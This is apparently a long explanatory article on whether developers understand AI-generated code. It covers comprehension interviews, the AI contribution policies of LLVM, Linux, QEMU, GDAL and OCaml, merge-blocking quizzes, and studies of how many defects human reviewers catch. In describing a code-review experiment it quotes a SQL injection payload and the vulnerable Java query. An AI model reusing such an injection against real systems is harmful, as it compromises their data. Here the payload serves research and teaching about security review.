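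Having two people grade the same interviews shows how often graders disagree. In a robotics course at the Swiss university EPFL, two teaching assistants graded students' explanations of algorithms. *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues, 2026) reports that their agreement was 0.70 to 0.79, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two graders each pass 80 percent of interviews, they would agree on 68 percent by chance alone, and a score of 0.70 would mean they agree on about 90 percent.

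Agreement between two graders doesn't prove they are right, because a fluent answer can fool both. Appeals catch some mistakes. In the course run by Sarne and colleagues, students contested five examination grades, and the staff upheld all five appeals at least in part. But nobody appeals an undeserved pass, so a team could have a senior developer give some of the people who passed a longer interview.

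### Interviewing the same developer repeatedly

One interview with each of five developers is more informative about a team than five interviews with one developer. Suppose that in a team of five, one developer understands none of her changes and the other four understand all of theirs. If everyone accepts the same number of changes, 20 percent of the team's changes are accepted without being understood, and a random sample of ten has about an 89 percent chance of including at least one of them. But if the team picks two developers at random and interviews each of them five times, it has only a 40 percent chance of including the one who doesn't understand her changes, and it will estimate the rate at either 0 or 50 percent.

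Real developers are less consistent than that. Statisticians often allow for repeated interviews with the same person by dividing the total number of interviews by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of interviews per person and r is the correlation between one person's results. If four developers each give five interviews and the correlation is 0.5, the twenty interviews provide about as much information as seven interviews with different people.

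Repetition can also raise scores. When students in the operating systems course retook an examination, the last score was higher in 45 of 58 cases, and the median change across all 58 was a gain of 11 points. Some students had probably learned from the first attempt. But students usually asked for a retake because they were unhappy with their grade, and a score that is low partly through bad luck tends to rise the next time anyway. A team that lets developers retake an interview should still use the first result in its estimate.

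### Repeating the AI's explanation

A coding agent usually explains its changes, and a developer may have read only the explanation. White, Rose and colleagues (2026) saw this happen in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, a study of 20 students who each read six pieces of Java code. The students could use Gemini, Google's AI model, for three of the pieces. They then answered four multiple-choice questions about each piece without the AI, with the code still on the screen but little time to reread it.

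About a quarter of the students described reading the AI's explanations in place of the code. "I then almost exclusively read the LLM output instead of the code," one wrote. Yet average quiz scores were nearly identical, at 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without. This is weak evidence that reading explanations does no harm, because more than half of the quizzes had perfect scores, which left little room for a difference to show. The averages also combine students who relied on the explanations with those who checked them against the code.

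White and colleagues also measured mental effort by having students press a button whenever a small motor on their arm or shoulder vibrated. Students reacted 11 percent more slowly in the tasks with AI, which suggests a heavier mental load, but they did not rate those tasks as more demanding. An interviewer should therefore not rely on a developer's own estimate of how much effort a change required.

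If the AI's explanation was correct and Dana can use it to answer questions about new cases, she understands the code, wherever she learned it. But suppose the agent had wrongly described `renew` as extending a loan "by 14 days from today". Dana could repeat that with confidence, and a colleague who asked only about the code's purpose would probably be satisfied. Her answer to the question about 7 March would expose the mistake, so an interview needs at least one input that the explanation doesn't cover.

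### How much people forget in two days

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues measured how much people remember of code they have just submitted. They had 55 computer science students write three short functions in C, using either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The students then answered ten questions without seeing their code, and the same ten again 48 hours later. Three markers graded the answers without knowing who had used AI.

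| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score immediately | 41% | 53% |
| Average score after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Accurately recalled a line of their code immediately | 48% | 85% |
| Accurately recalled a line after 48 hours | 45% | 65% |

The gap between the groups was there at the end of the session and did not clearly change over the next two days. Students who had used ChatGPT seem to have taken in less to begin with, and they had also spent about a third less time on the tasks. Average scores dropped only slightly over the two days, so a team that interviews a developer on Wednesday about a change from Monday should still get a fair result. But the experiment may understate forgetting, because answering the questions once is practice for answering them again, and students knew a second round was coming. It also provides no evidence about longer delays.

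The students who had worked without AI remembered exact lines less well over time. This is a reason to keep the code on the screen during an interview and to ask what it does rather than test recall of its exact wording.

### Preparation and fear of appraisal

Once developers expect interviews, some will prepare for them. That helps if they prepare by reading their changes properly before accepting them, but the failure rate then can't show how well they understood their code before the interviews began. A team that wants to measure that should hold its first round with little notice and use the result as its baseline.

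Preparing only for the interview is less useful. A developer who hears on Monday that she will face questions on Wednesday can study that one change and accept the rest unread. Interviewers can prevent most of this by drawing changes after acceptance and giving an hour's notice. In the workshop report, another teacher calls in only some of the students each week, so nobody knows when their turn will come. Memorised answers also help little if the interviewer makes up new inputs. The examiner in the operating systems course could change the input, or propose an edit and ask what would happen, so students had to prepare by studying their own code.

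Developers may also worry that a bad interview will count against them in decisions about pay or promotion. They could then label AI-generated code as their own, split changes until each is trivial, or dispute every grade. But removing all consequences can make the results harder to interpret. Lehtinen and colleagues gave students full marks for any answer, and could not be sure afterwards whether the questions had measured understanding or only how carefully the students answered.

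To lower the stakes, someone other than the developer's manager should ask the questions, and managers should see only the results for the whole team, though in a very small team these may still reveal who failed. The interviewer should stop if the developer becomes distressed. After a failed interview, the developer and a colleague should go through the code until one of them can answer the questions, or else replace it.

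## Project rules and tools that demand an explanation before merging

Spot-check interviews happen after a developer has accepted a change, and a team has time for only a few. Some open-source projects instead expect contributors to be able to explain their code before the project merges it. LLVM, a large collection of compiler-building software, has one of the most explicit rules of this kind.

### What LLVM contributors must read and answer

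LLVM's AI tool policy allows contributors to use whatever tools they like, but they must read and review all AI-generated code and text before asking anyone else to review it. They count as the author, are fully accountable for the contribution and should be able to answer questions about it during review. They must also label contributions that contain a substantial amount of AI output.

Reid Kleckner, who drafted the policy, wrote in the discussion thread *LLVM AI tool policy* that he found an earlier draft's idea of "owning the contribution" too vague. He wanted contributors never to find themselves saying "I don't know, an LLM did it". In January, Kleckner (2026) reported in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it* that LLVM's project council had given positive feedback.

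The project's maintainers enforce the policy case by case. They can't observe whether a contributor has read the code, but they can ask about it. The policy has no set questions or pass mark. A maintainer who thinks a pull request falls short pastes in a standard reply to request a justification for spending review time on it. If the contributor doesn't improve the change, for example by making it smaller or simpler, maintainers can ask moderators to lock the conversation.

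A contributor could have an AI system answer the questions. The policy seems to allow this if the contributor has read and reviewed the answer, because it treats comments on pull requests like any other contribution, although it discourages passing reviewers' feedback to a language model. DevClass described a stricter rule, that contributors must answer without going back to the AI that generated the code, and one participant in the discussion assumed that the policy would rule out AI-written answers. Asking about a new case in a written exchange doesn't prevent them, because a model can answer that too.

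### The cost to reviewers

LLVM's main argument for the policy is about reviewers' time. Maintainers used to review almost any change, because submitting one suggested that the person might become a long-term contributor. AI tools have made changes easier to produce but not to review. Under the policy's "golden rule", the project should gain more from a contribution than its maintainers give up by reviewing it. Contributions that fail this test are "extractive", a term from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public*.

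Suppose Ana needs three hours to write a change by hand, and Dana needs one hour to review it. With a coding agent, Ana submits a change after ten minutes without reading it. Dana now needs two hours to review it, because she has to work out things Ana would have known if she had written the code herself. Their combined time has fallen from four hours to two hours and ten minutes, but Dana's time has doubled. A project with many contributors and few reviewers will run out of review time first.

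In the LLVM thread *Our AI policy vs code of conduct and vs reality*, a participant described a contributor who had admitted using AI to write code "of terrible quality". The contributor's latest pull request had drawn more than 100 comments. It did not mention AI, and the rules did not yet require an AI label. The participant warned that reviewers would burn out if LLVM welcomed both newcomers and AI-generated code.

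Reviewers also lose a chance to teach. In *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?*, a maintainer of OpenStreetMap's website complained that helping a new contributor is wasted effort if no human learns from the comments. LLVM forbids using AI on tasks labelled "good first issue" because these tasks exist to help newcomers learn.

LLVM does not always rely on human understanding, however. One of the policy's examples of a good contribution includes a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether an optimisation preserves what a program does. Such a proof is better evidence of correctness than a fluent explanation. The project council has also exempted a bot that uses language models to maintain build files, which control how the software is compiled. One participant in the original discussion had predicted that LLVM would need exceptions for simple maintenance work.

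### Linux and QEMU

The Linux kernel's rules emphasise legal responsibility. According to its *AI Coding Assistants*, only a human, not an AI agent, may add the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies a contributor's right to submit the code. The human must also review all AI-generated code, comply with licensing rules and take full responsibility, according to the list reproduced in *Guidance for AI tools and developers using AI assistance*. The list does not include being able to explain the code, although contributors must still follow the kernel's ordinary development process.

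These rules grew out of a 2025 meeting of kernel maintainers. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), Sasha Levin promised to write them down but did not commit to enforcing them. Contributors should disclose AI help in an "Assisted-by" line that names the model. In July 2026, Brauner proposed shortening this to "Assisted-by: LLM" because naming models gives their makers free advertising (*coding-assistants*, 2026). According to a message accompanying the proposal, at least one maintainer deletes the line before applying patches. If others do the same, it will be hard to find out later whether AI-assisted patches caused more trouble than the rest.

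LLVM's policy cites QEMU, a program that emulates computer hardware, as a project that bans AI content generators. Kant (2025), in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*, called QEMU's policy "much stricter" than LLVM's, though QEMU's policy has a section on exceptions. A ban may save reviewers time, but it doesn't test whether developers understand the code they submit. It would forbid a developer from submitting a generated `late_fee` function even if they could explain every line, but it wouldn't stop them from submitting one they had copied from an old project and couldn't explain.

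Bans and labels also depend on contributors' honesty. In the OCaml forum thread *Rejecting AI-generated code*, a software maintainer complained that some contributors hide their use of AI.

### Why GDAL changed its policy

GDAL, a library for reading and converting map data, provides the most direct evidence of how such a rule works. The project began work on its AI policy on 9 February 2026 and revised it on 18 May (Rouault, 2026, *RFC 111*). The standard reply to violations in GDAL's *LLM tool policy* matches LLVM's almost word for word.

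Even Rouault, the maintainer who proposed the policy, considered it "mostly a failure" after two months. His explanation in *AI slope reaching our projects* was that contributors may read every line carefully and believe they understand it, but they often lack the experience to judge it critically, which is why they needed AI in the first place. If he is right, an honest contributor could answer every question about what the code does and still not notice that it is bad.

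The next day, Rouault said in *AI/LLM tool policy* that he would probably stop reviewing AI-generated pull requests. He wrote in *Floating an idea* that reviewing had always been tiring, but he used to know that the contributor had put in effort too. He could no longer tell whether a reply to his comments came from the contributor, the AI or both.

In May, Rouault proposed in *RFC111 AI/LLM tool policy* to "drastically limit" the use of AI. Praliaskouski (2026) replied in the same thread, asking for examples of the harm. He had looked through several pages of pull requests and found that most were Rouault's own, with too few from other people to justify the change.

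Rouault answered with an example of a flaw in AI-generated code that he had missed in review. The code used special processor instructions, which programmers choose for speed. It forced every value into the range from 0 to 255, then used an instruction that does this anyway. The extra step wasted time without changing the result, so a test of the output would have passed. Somebody who understood the instruction could have spotted the waste, but Rouault missed it even though he is an expert.

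Rouault announced in *Motion* that nine members of the project's steering committee, including himself, had voted for the revised policy. The episode shows that the first policy did not relieve the maintainer who had proposed it. Nobody counted how often contributors failed to understand their code, and there are no figures for review time or defects before and after either policy.

Other projects still see value in requiring contributors to understand the code they submit. In *Tightening AI submission policy?*, a developer of the mapping program QGIS suggested that QGIS combine GDAL's policy with a rule from the game engine Godot. Godot's contributors may submit only code they fully understand and are prepared to explain to a maintainer.

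### The 13,000-line pull request

In November 2025 Joel Reymont submitted more than 13,000 lines of AI-generated code to the OCaml programming language. The change would have added debugging information to compiled programs, so that developers could pause them and see which line was running and what the variables contained. In the OCaml forum thread *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*, Reymont said Claude had written most of the code, and OpenAI's Codex had reviewed it and written roughly the last tenth.

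Reymont had not written any of the code himself, but had spent several days directing and reviewing the work. He was not a compiler developer and would not have known how to build the feature. Still, he said he could "follow, understand and reason about" the implementation, and he invited people to bring any problems to him. He added that all the tests passed. By his own account, he met LLVM's standard.

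The files named Mark Shinwell as an author, although he had not submitted them. Shinwell contributes to OxCaml, a separate version of OCaml that already had similar debugging support. When asked about this, Reymont replied, "Beats me. AI decided to do so and I didn't question it" (quoted in stein, 2025). This is almost exactly the answer that Kleckner wanted to rule out. Reymont may still have understood how the code worked, since that doesn't require knowing where it came from, but he submitted it without questioning a puzzling attribution that concerned whether the project could legally use the code.

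One forum participant thought the work was largely a copy of OxCaml's, because it even lacked the same features. Reymont had an AI system compare the two, and it reported substantial differences. (21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request* says that Shinwell asked an AI about copying, but Reymont's post describes his own check.) An AI system's opinion is weak evidence of whether the code was copied, and a maintainer would have had to compare the code to be sure.

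Gabriel Scherer, an OCaml maintainer, closed the pull request. According to 21CTO, he objected to the legal uncertainty over authorship and the lack of prior design discussion. He also objected that the project had too few reviewers for a change this size, that it might have to maintain the code for years, and that the OxCaml developers were already working on the same feature, but none of these objections was that the code didn't work.

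Most of them would also have remained if Reymont had explained every line perfectly. At an illustrative speed of 300 lines an hour, a reviewer would need more than 43 hours to read 13,000 lines once. Reymont could have shortened the review by pointing out the important parts, but a reviewer would still have had to check them.

Reymont concluded that his way of working was incompatible with the projects he had approached. They wanted to discuss and agree on a feature before anyone built it, while he found AI most efficient when he let it build first. A maintainer he quotes agreed that the two processes clashed and thought OCaml's lack of a clear AI policy had added to the uncertainty. For a change this large, a demand for an explanation comes too late. Reymont would have learned much earlier whether anybody was willing to review the change if he had first agreed with the maintainers on the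 design and on submitting it in small pieces.

### Did Amazon require senior sign-off?

Companies can require a more senior employee's approval instead of an explanation from the author. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon did this after outages of its shopping site. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote in a briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted changes, according to *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a repost of the report.

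Amazon says reports of new approval requirements are false. It says only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the cause was unrelated to AI and blames systems that let the engineer's error spread too far.

Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, reported both the alleged rule and the denial. Fortune (2026) added that the Financial Times had seen two versions of a document prepared for the meeting. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but somebody removed the phrase before the meeting. The deletion could have been a correction or an attempt to play down the problem. Whether the rule existed is still disputed. Treadwell's note may have described a plan that never took effect,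 but neither side has said so.

No one has published figures on how such a rule affected outages or defects, at Amazon or elsewhere. It might not have prevented the incident Amazon describes, because the mistake came from bad advice, not generated code. To catch the mistake, a senior engineer would have had to ask the engineer how they knew the advice was right, and then look at the wiki page.

### Quizzes that block a merge

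Some tools automatically quiz authors on their pull requests. PR Quiz, which dkamm introduced in *Show HN*, has a language model write a multiple-choice quiz about a pull request and prevents the author from merging it until she passes. According to the project page, *PR Quiz*, authors get three attempts by default, but a team can allow unlimited attempts. *PR Guard* (Mohammad, 2025) describes a similar tool that posts three questions as a comment. The author replies in her own words, and a model judges whether she understands the change.

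An author can paste these questions into a chatbot, just as she can with a maintainer's. If they are multiple-choice, she may be able to pass by guessing instead. Suppose a quiz has three questions with four options each, and she has to get all three right. Her chance of guessing correctly on the first attempt is 1 in 64, or about 1.6 percent. But if the tool shows which answers were wrong and repeats the same questions, she can rule out options. Her chance of passing within three attempts is then (3/4)³, or 42 percent, and she is certain to pass by the fourth. New questions after each failure would keep her chance over three attempts below 5 percent.

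Quizzes also take time. A team that merges 50 changes a week and spends four minutes on each quiz loses three hours and twenty minutes a week, much of it on trivial edits. PR Quiz therefore lets teams set a minimum size for changes and skips certain generated files by default. But size is a poor guide to risk. A minimum of 20 lines would exempt all of `late_fee`, and also a later edit that changes `<=` to `<` and so charges borrowers on the third day.

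A more serious problem is that a quiz the model writes from the code alone can miss a bug. Suppose again that the library has changed its rule and a book four days late should cost 50 cents, while `late_fee` still charges 2 dollars. One quiz question is what the function returns for 4. Dana answers 2 dollars, which is right about the code, so she is allowed to merge the faulty function. An automated test based on the library's rule would check for 50 cents and fail.

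Tests are therefore the better safeguard when somebody can state the correct result in advance. But they cover only the cases somebody thought of, and they don't help Dana change the function next year. A quiz could help with that if it made her read the code. Nobody appears to have published data on whether PR Quiz or PR Guard does this or reduces defects. A company could find out by requiring quizzes for a random half of its developers and later testing both halves on their own changes.

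### Assistants that make users think first

Another approach is to involve the user while the AI is producing the code. Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) developed seven techniques for this, aimed at people learning to program, and compared them in an experiment with 82 participants. They then refined the most promising techniques and tested them with 42 more participants. They measured how much friction each technique caused and how well learners could solve similar tasks afterwards without AI. In the most effective technique, learners worked through a problem step by step and had to say what needed to happen at each step before the assistant revealed the code.

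Before writing `late_fee`, such an assistant might ask Dana what a borrower should pay on the third day and on the fourth. To answer, she would have to look up the library's rule and decide how to count the days. She could later explain that decision, whereas a quiz after the fact may only prompt her to invent a reason. She could also compare the code with her answers.

These experiments were about learning, so they don't show whether professional developers would catch more faults this way or tolerate the interruptions. Many might not tolerate them, since even the chatbot group in Balepur and colleagues' experiment would have preferred an agent.

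## How many defects human reviewers catch in human-written code

Rouault missed a flaw in AI-generated code despite being an expert. Whether that is evidence about AI depends on how often reviewers miss flaws in human-written code, and they miss many. In one experiment, 146 people reviewed human-written code. About two thirds of those who could have found a textbook security hole found it. About half of all participants found an ordinary bug, and only a fifth of those given code with a missing input check noticed it.

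### Comments, defects and detection rates

To calculate a detection rate, researchers need to know how many defects the code contained. Suppose they plant ten in a change to the library's software, and Ana and Ben review it separately.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Comments about names, layout and the like | 10 | 0 |
| False alarms | 1 | 2 |
| Planted defects found | 3 | 4 |
| Total comments | 14 | 6 |
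| Detection rate | 30% | 40% |

Ben caught more defects than Ana, although she looks more diligent in the review tool because she wrote more than twice as many comments. He also raised more false alarms, which took up the author's time. An experiment should report both the detection rate and the false alarms, because a reviewer who marked every line as faulty would have a detection rate of 100 percent without helping the author.

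In an ordinary project, nobody knows how many defects the code contains, so Ana's three could be all of them or three out of thirty. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) searched 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects and identified 413 changes with security vulnerabilities, about one in 650. That count leaves out any vulnerabilities the search missed, so it doesn't show what share reviewers catch.

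To calculate the share of defects that reviewers catch, researchers need to know how many the code contains. They can plant the defects themselves, or add the defects that turn up later in testing and use to those that reviewers found. The best-known figure for code inspection, 82 percent, comes from the second method.

### Formal inspection and its 82 percent

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a method that IBM used for both program designs and code. About four people take part: the designer, the coder, a tester and a trained moderator, preferably from an unrelated project. Each first studies the material alone, along with checklists of common errors. One checklist includes whether the code tests the correct condition, so a reader of `late_fee` would check whether `<=` should be `<`.

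The team then meets. One member talks through the material, covering every branch at least once, and the others look for errors. They record each error but don't discuss how to fix it. Fagan advised stopping after two hours because teams find fewer errors after that. The author later corrects the errors and the moderator checks the corrections. If more than 5 percent of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

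For operating systems and similar software, Fagan suggested planning for 125 lines of code an hour in preparation and 150 in the meeting. At that pace, four people spend a total of about 59 hours on a thousand lines, not counting time for corrections.

The 82 percent comes from a program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna. Inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements. The programmers' own testing then found another 8, while acceptance testing and six months of use found none. Fagan divided the errors found by inspection by the total:

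38 / (38 + 8) = 0.82

This total includes only errors that somebody noticed. If another 10 per thousand had gone unnoticed, inspections would have caught 38 out of 56, or 68 percent. Fagan also warned that IBM's results did not represent every situation. In one operating-system project, inspections found about two thirds of the errors reported during development.

The 82 percent is not comparable to the detection rate of a single reviewer today. It combines the inspection of the design with that of the code, so it includes errors that the team removed before anyone had written the code. It is also the rate for a whole team. Four people who each independently found 35 percent of the errors would together find 82 percent (1 − 0.65^4). Fagan's teams inspected code before its first tests, whereas many reviewers now see a change only after automated tests have caught some of the easier errors.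 The teams also counted small faults, such as an introductory comment that "needs expansion", which appears in Fagan's sample list of errors.

### What reviewers write about today

Inspection meetings are hard to schedule, and tight deadlines make reviews easy to skip. *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby et al., 2014) therefore described it as surprising that most large, successful open-source projects had adopted peer review. But the form of review that spread is much lighter than Fagan's inspections. Usually one or two people read the changed lines in a review tool when they have time and write comments beside them.

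*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) compared what Microsoft's developers wanted from code review with what they got. Of 873 programmers, 44 percent ranked finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code, more than any other reason. Yet of 570 review comments sorted by subject, only 78 (14 percent) were about defects, and most of these concerned small logic errors, such as a wrong condition. Five were about security. The largest group, 165 comments (29 percent), suggested improvements such as clearer code or the removal of unused lines.

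These are shares of comments, and a single defect can produce several comments. Bacchelli and Bird also sampled only discussions with at least two comments. If a reviewer wrote "this should be `<=`" and the author fixed it without replying, that defect could not appear in the sample.

Reviewers' comments also differ from the changes developers make. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) classified more than 1,400 changes made between the code developers submitted and the code reviewers finally accepted. Two samples came from ConQAT, which monitors software quality, and one from GROMACS, which simulates molecules. In the three samples, 19, about 25 and 31 percent of the changes affected what the software did. The rest made the code easier to maintain, for instance by correcting code comments or renaming variables.

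Between 7 and 35 percent of the reviewers' suggestions led to no change, and 10 to 22 percent of the changes did not respond to any written comment. According to ConQAT's developers, authors nearly always made these changes on their own initiative. Counting only comments would therefore include suggestions that the author dropped and miss problems that the author noticed while revising.

The roughly 75 to 25 split is compatible with any detection rate, so it isn't evidence that reviewers are bad at finding functional defects, though people sometimes take it that way. Suppose that in each of two projects, reviewers ask for 30 better names and find 10 functional defects, which is a 75 to 25 split. If the code had 10 functional defects in the first project and 100 in the second, the detection rates are 100 and 10 percent.

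Bacchelli and Bird found some evidence that reviewers miss defects. Several of the developers they interviewed complained that colleagues looked for easy errors. One had often seen reviewers comment on formatting and overlook security problems. These accounts make a low detection rate plausible, but they can't be used to estimate it.

The two projects that Beller and colleagues studied were also unusually strict. Of the more than 30 open-source projects they looked at that claimed to review code, only these two had a documented history of reviewing every change. Even so, more than half of the tasks in two of the three samples passed review without any changes. The code may have been good, or the reviewers may have approved it too easily.

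### A textbook attack and a missing check

For *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues planted defects in the code, so they knew what reviewers should have found. Their 146 participants, most of them software developers, reviewed a Java change of about 140 lines for managing employees' vacations. The researchers told participants that they wanted to improve code review, but did not mention security.

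Eighty participants, chosen at random, received a version containing this statement:

```java
String query =
    "SELECT * FROM tblemployees WHERE employeeID='" + employeeID + "'";
```

The program inserts the user's input unchanged into a database command. Typing `' OR '1'='1` instead of an employee number makes the command's condition true for every employee. This attack, called SQL injection, appears in textbooks and a well-known web comic.

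The other 66 participants received a version that accepted a number from the user without checking its range, so a negative number gave the user an unfair benefit. In a vacation system, for example, a request for −5 days might add five days to the employee's balance.

After the first review, participants answered questions about their security knowledge. The researchers then told them that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying which kind, and invited those who had not found it to look again.

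| | SQL injection | Missing range check |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

These figures come from the counts in the paper's tables. Its text gives 18 percent for the missing check in the first review, but 14 out of 66 is 21 percent. The paper also says that participants were "seven times more likely" to detect the SQL injection, but seven is the odds ratio. The detection rate was about three times as high.

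Braz and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity, because reviewers recognise an attack they have seen before. This fits the participants' own explanations, but the two defects also differ in visibility. The SQL injection is on a line that a reviewer can point to, while the range check is missing, like the children's exemption in the earlier `late_fee` example. With only one defect of each kind, the experiment can't separate the effect of familiarity from that of visibility.

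Both versions also contained an ordinary bug that made the program handle a rare case wrongly. Of the 146 participants, 76 (52 percent) found it. This is probably the most useful single figure for everyday review, although it too is based on one bug.

### What the warning changed

The warning helped 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection (46 percent) and 7 of the 52 who had missed the absent check (13 percent). Many of the people it helped said they had been thinking about other things. "At first I was looking mainly for good programming practices," one said. They knew enough to recognise the vulnerability but had not used that knowledge.

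A second look might have helped even without a warning, and the experiment had no group that reviewed the code again without one. But nobody found the ordinary bug on the second attempt, which suggests that rereading alone achieved little, although the comparison is imperfect because participants were looking for a security problem by then. The security questions they answered between the two reviews may also have contributed to the effect.

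Participants knew from the warning that a vulnerability existed, which a team normally can't promise its reviewers. A project's review guide can only instruct them to look for one, and most changes will have none. Reviewers who follow such a guide might give up sooner or raise more false alarms. Braz and colleagues counted only whether participants found the planted vulnerability, and did not report false alarms from either review.

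Even so, the warning didn't help most of the people who had missed the range check. Eight participants mistook the ordinary bug for the vulnerability, so they may have stopped looking once they had found it. Others said they lacked the knowledge, which a reminder can't provide.

Without prompting, reviewers don't seem to think much about security. Braz and Bacchelli later interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners for a 2022 paper, and most did not immediately mention security as a focus of their reviews. This agrees with the small number of security comments at Microsoft. Braz and colleagues also cite a study of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, in which about 1 percent of review comments concerned possible security flaws.

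The experiment probably overstates how much reviewers catch at work, because the researchers excluded people who skimmed the code or wrote no comments, and such people approve changes in real projects. But participants also had nothing at stake and didn't know the software, and a developer who will have to repair her own product may take more care.

### Thirty hired reviewers and seven vulnerabilities

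Reviewers can miss security problems even when told from the start to look for them. Braz and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which Edmundson and others hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three types, including SQL injection, and none of the developers found all seven.

The average detection rate could have been fairly high even though none of the 30 developers found all seven vulnerabilities. If every developer had a 70 percent chance of finding each vulnerability, independently of the others, the chance of one developer finding all seven would be 0.7^7, or about 8 percent, and the chance that none of the 30 did would also be about 8 percent. A single vulnerability that was very hard to spot would also be enough to produce this result. The result does show that one hired reviewer is not a reliable safeguard. Braz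 and colleagues summarise the experiment as showing relatively low effectiveness.

Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some reviewers may have found more because they were more willing to report anything suspicious. A team that rewarded reviewers for every vulnerability they found would also get more false alarms. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective, so hiring a senior reviewer does not guarantee a better review.

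### Understanding, size and speed

In the Microsoft survey, programmers said finding defects required more understanding of a change than any other goal of review. Of the 873 respondents, 91 percent said they took longer to review unfamiliar files, and 82 percent said reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, generally deeper and more detailed. Nobody checked these opinions against defects that reviewers had missed.

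The experiment by Oertel and colleagues supports them to some extent, since people missed more errors in unfamiliar code than in their own, though memory may explain part of the gap. In the vacation experiment, people who reviewed code often, and those who thought about vulnerabilities when writing code, were more likely to find the planted one. These habits may make people better at finding defects, or people who are already good at it may review more code.

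The evidence about the size of a change is harder to interpret. Beller and colleagues analysed 973 ConQAT tasks and found that developers made more alterations during review when the original change was larger. Each additional file was associated with about 5 percent more alterations. The choice of reviewer made no detectable difference, which the developers attributed to their years of working together.

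More alterations don't mean reviewers caught a larger share of the defects. Suppose a 50-line change has two defects and Dana finds one, while a 500-line change has twenty and she finds five. She finds five times as many defects in the large change, but her detection rate falls from 50 to 25 percent. Braz and colleagues expect large changes to be harder to review and caution that their results may not apply to such changes.

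Fagan offered his reading speeds as conservative figures for planning and did not test whether slower teams found more defects, though advice to review slowly is often based on them. Inspectors of the Aetna program prepared at 709 lines of code an hour and covered 539 an hour in the meeting, roughly four to six times the speeds for operating systems, yet this was the project with the 82 percent catch rate. The program was a business application, which may be easier to follow than an operating system, so the result doesn't show that fast reading is safe. To measure the effect of speed, researchers would have to give reviewers the same code with the same planted defects and vary only the time.

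## How many defects reviewers catch in AI-written code

Reviewers miss many defects in human-written code, so a low detection rate in AI-written code would not by itself show that AI makes review harder. A fair test would give similar people both kinds of code, with known defects, and count what they find in each. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. In the closest ones, people were tested only on AI-written material and caught from just under half to four fifths of the errors. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, participants caught half of the ordinary bugs and two thirds of the SQL injections in human-written code. These figures show no clear gap between AI-written and human-written work, but the tasks differ too much to rule one out.

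Part of that range comes from two experiments described earlier. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 45 or 58 percent of the bugs in Copilot's code. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, participants found 80 percent of the errors planted in code they had just produced with a model. The only human-written code in that experiment was the participants' own, so it can't serve as the comparison.

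Researchers who run the direct comparison will have to choose which defects to use. Replacing `<=` with `<` in both a human-written and an AI-written `late_fee` would show whether the surrounding code makes the same error harder to notice. AI-written code often has tidy names and comments, which might make a faulty line look trustworthy. But planted errors leave out the mistakes AI systems make on their own, which may be of different kinds. If researchers use natural mistakes instead, they can't tell whether a lower detection rate comes from the kind of mistake or from the code around it.

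### Judging AI-written assertions

An assertion is a line of code that stops the program with an error if a stated condition is false. Some researchers want AI systems to write assertions along with code, so that a reviewer can check a few short statements about the result and skip much of the implementation. This saves work only if reviewers can tell whether an assertion is correct.

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested this with 86 Python programmers. Each saw ten short functions, with a description of what the function does and an assertion about its result. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, had written the assertions. Participants had to assume that the function was correct and judge whether the assertion was too. An assertion counted as wrong if it rejected at least one correct result. Here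 is one that a model might write for `late_fee`:

```python
assert fee == min(days_late * 0.50, 10.00)
```

The 50 cents and the 10-dollar limit both match the library's rule, but the assertion leaves out the free period. The correct fee for a book two days late is zero, but the assertion requires 1 dollar. Kaufman and colleagues also had ten developers think aloud while judging assertions. They often compared an assertion with the description clause by clause, which works badly when each clause looks right but the assertion as a whole is wrong.

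Participants accepted 74 percent of the correct assertions but rejected only 49 percent of the wrong ones, and were about equally confident in both cases, at roughly 4 out of 5. They were not guessing, although a coin toss would also have caught half of the wrong assertions. They accepted correct assertions more often than wrong ones (74 versus 51 percent), so they could tell the two apart to some extent. They also leaned towards accepting assertions, and reviewers with that tendency rarely raise false alarms but often miss errors.

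Some assertions came with a plain-language explanation, which made no overall difference to how accurately participants judged them. When the explanation added or left out a condition, the odds of a correct judgement were 0.58 times the odds with an exact explanation (p = 0.037). Participants were still slightly more confident with these flawed explanations than with none (4.25 versus 3.99). The effect on accuracy is only just statistically significant, but it is in the same direction as the result for students who read an AI's explanation instead of the code.

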